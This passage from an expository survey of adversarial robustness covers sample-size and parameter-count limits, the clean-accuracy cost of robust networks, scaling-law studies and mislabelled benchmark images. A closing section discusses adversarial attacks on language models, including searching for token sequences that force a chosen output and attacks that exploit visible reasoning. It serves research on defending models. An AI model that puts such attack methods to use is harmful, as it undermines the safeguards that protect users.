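apart from a logarithmic factor. Quadrupling the number of pixels therefore doubles the requirement. A single example gives only a rough estimate of each component of the centre. On ordinary inputs, the errors in these estimates largely cancel, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

This limit holds for every representation learned from those examples alone. Training could still avoid it by adding knowledge from other sources, and the use of part labels and brain recordings is an attempt to do this.

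The limit also depends on the data. In another model, every input value is −1 or +1, and linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But rounding each value to −1 or +1 before classification removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. This fits the success of rounding on handwritten digits.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a network under attack correctly classified nearly all its training images but only 47% of the test images. Synthetic training images later improved robustness, which also suggests that too little data was part of the problem.

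### Smooth functions need many parameters

A robust classifier's output has to change slowly as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with $p$ parameters that closely fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions must have

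$$L\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. With 50,000 parameters, the formula gives about 55. Bringing it down to 1 takes about 154 million parameters.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions which means that a slowly changing function is almost constant over most inputs. Any one fixed function of this kind is very unlikely to match many random labels, with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ clearly different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

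The law also assumes that the weights aren't astronomically large and that the model fits the training labels so closely that it fits some of their noise, so stopping training earlier could avoid the limit. Bubeck and Sellke suggest, in an estimate they call "highly speculative", that a robust ImageNet model needs at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. Robust networks at the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$.

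Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness on new images. For example, one of the paper's constructions puts a smooth bump on every training image and outputs zero everywhere else. It fits any labels smoothly with about $nd$ parameters, but it is useless for an image that isn't close to a training image.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to accuracy on new, attacked inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) partly connects the two by relating the Lipschitz constant to the gap between training and test performance under attack. Its general bound, which doesn't need isoperimetry, grows as $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 that is about 1.004, too small to restrict anything in practice. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) also drops the isoperimetry assumption. It finds that extra parameters can help when the number of examples grows polynomially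 with the dimension, but that no smooth fit exists when the number of examples grows faster than exponentially.

These theorems do not rule out a robust image classifier. But they suggest that a small model trained on a small dataset may fail however well designed its representation is, and most of the alternatives were tested only at that scale.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered images, which discourages people from using them. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points. The middle column includes only networks for which an ordinary version of exactly the same design had a published score.

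| Test set and norm | Compared with the same design | Compared with the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, max | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, max | −8.5 | −17.9 |

Comparing robust networks with the best ordinary network exaggerates how much accuracy they lose by being robust, because the best ordinary network often has a better design or more training data. Even so, only two robust networks are more accurate than an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, each by about 0.4 points.

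The averages also include old networks. On clean images, RobustBench's current leader on CIFAR-10 is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on the same leaderboard, though it is nearly six points below the best ordinary result of 99.5%. In the CIFAR-10 max-norm group, the system closest to that result combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and is 4.27 points below it.

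Better training can improve both clean and robust accuracy, but progress has been slow. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which proposes one such training method, lists earlier results for a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10. A method from 2020 reached 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, and one from 2025 reached 82.27% and 50.75%. On CIFAR-100, both figures rose by a little over two percentage points.

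Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from fragile textures. If so, a robust network can be expected to lose some accuracy, because it has to give up those textures and replace them with other evidence. A new representation could reduce this loss only by making that other evidence easier to learn.

### What more compute could buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far the standard method could go with more computation. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss with a formula of the form

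$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Less realistic training images increase both $B$ and $E$.

The formula made training more efficient. A network with 79 million parameters used the same computation as the previous leader, which had 267 million, and its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher. The largest run produced the network that now leads RobustBench.

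The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. Matching the study's estimate of human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The study's largest run took more than $10^{21}$ operations. The estimate extrapolates a trend from one family of networks and one training method over almost nine orders of magnitude, so a better method could change it completely. Still, it makes a solution by size alone look impractical. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise found that larger models didn't bring proportionate gains.

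*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more hopeful result, that the rate at which altered images fool a network falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. However, that rate is an average over random perturbations, masks, image damage such as blur, and unusual renditions of objects, so it is weak evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks.

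### Which changes should a classifier ignore?

The predicted limit of 90% may come partly from the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Assuming the three would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. This is much better evidence than Fort's two selected pictures that a change of 8/255 can alter what people see in such small images. But the attack didn't cause every human error, because the same people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions.

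Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The benchmark therefore somewhat understates the network's robustness, but most of the gap between the network and people remains. The comparison also favors people, because the attack targeted only the network.

A norm budget can also be too small to include changes that people ignore, such as a slight rotation, but enlarging it to include them would let the attacker change the object itself. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this problem affects robust classifiers as well as their scoring. The researchers reversed the usual attack, making small changes that altered the label people gave but not the classifier's answer. Some of these classifiers had a proof of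 robustness covering the change, so the proof guaranteed that they would give the wrong answer.

Suppose the correct class changes once an attacker alters an image by 0.5, but the training data also contain a cue, such as the background, that takes a change of 1.5 to reverse. A classifier that relies on the background can be provably stable up to 1.5, but between 0.5 and 1.5 its unchanged answer is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such overly robust cues in standard datasets allow classifiers to be too insensitive. They also found that defences against ordinary attacks made classifiers worse at detecting changes that alter the correct class.

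Several alternatives could make a model more likely to ignore meaningful changes to its input. A coarse codebook or a step that repairs wrong attributes makes the answer more stable whether or not the change matters, as happened in Chen and Zhao's circuit at its largest repair radius.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. Another remedy is to limit attacks to changes that preserve the label. Both require knowing how people would label the altered images, and a model that predicted this reliably would already solve much of the original problem.

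### How much of this applies to language models?

The image results apply most directly to language models that also accept pictures, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues' attacks on image tokenizers showed. Theorems about spheres, max norms and Lipschitz constants don't apply to text without new definitions of distance.

The argument about oversized concepts may carry over better. Salvatore and colleagues expect that, for any word, exponentially many meaningless sequences would make a language model predict it next with high probability. They haven't measured this, but the number of possible sequences makes it plausible. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Even if only one in $10^{50}$ had this effect, about $10^{52}$ would. Random testing would almost never find one, but an attacker can search for them.

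Greater size hasn't clearly solved the problem for language models either. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reviews mixed earlier findings, in which larger models resisted some attacks better but did worse on other problems. It also notes that many attacks succeed more often when the attacker uses more computation. Testing a few models against an attack of fixed strength can therefore give a misleading trend. It matters more whether defence or attack improves faster as both sides use more computation.

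Language models can also spend extra computation on each request. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this mostly on small models that process both images and text. It found that extra computation can greatly improve robustness if training has enabled the model to apply its security instructions to attacked inputs. Better performance on ordinary inputs wasn't enough. Adversarial training can give a model this ability but can also reduce its performance on ordinary data, as it does in image classifiers. The paper also cites work by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which extra computation increased the risk when attackers could see the model's reasoning or the model acted on its own.

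It is even harder to decide which changes a language model should ignore, since a single added word can be either irrelevant or decisive.
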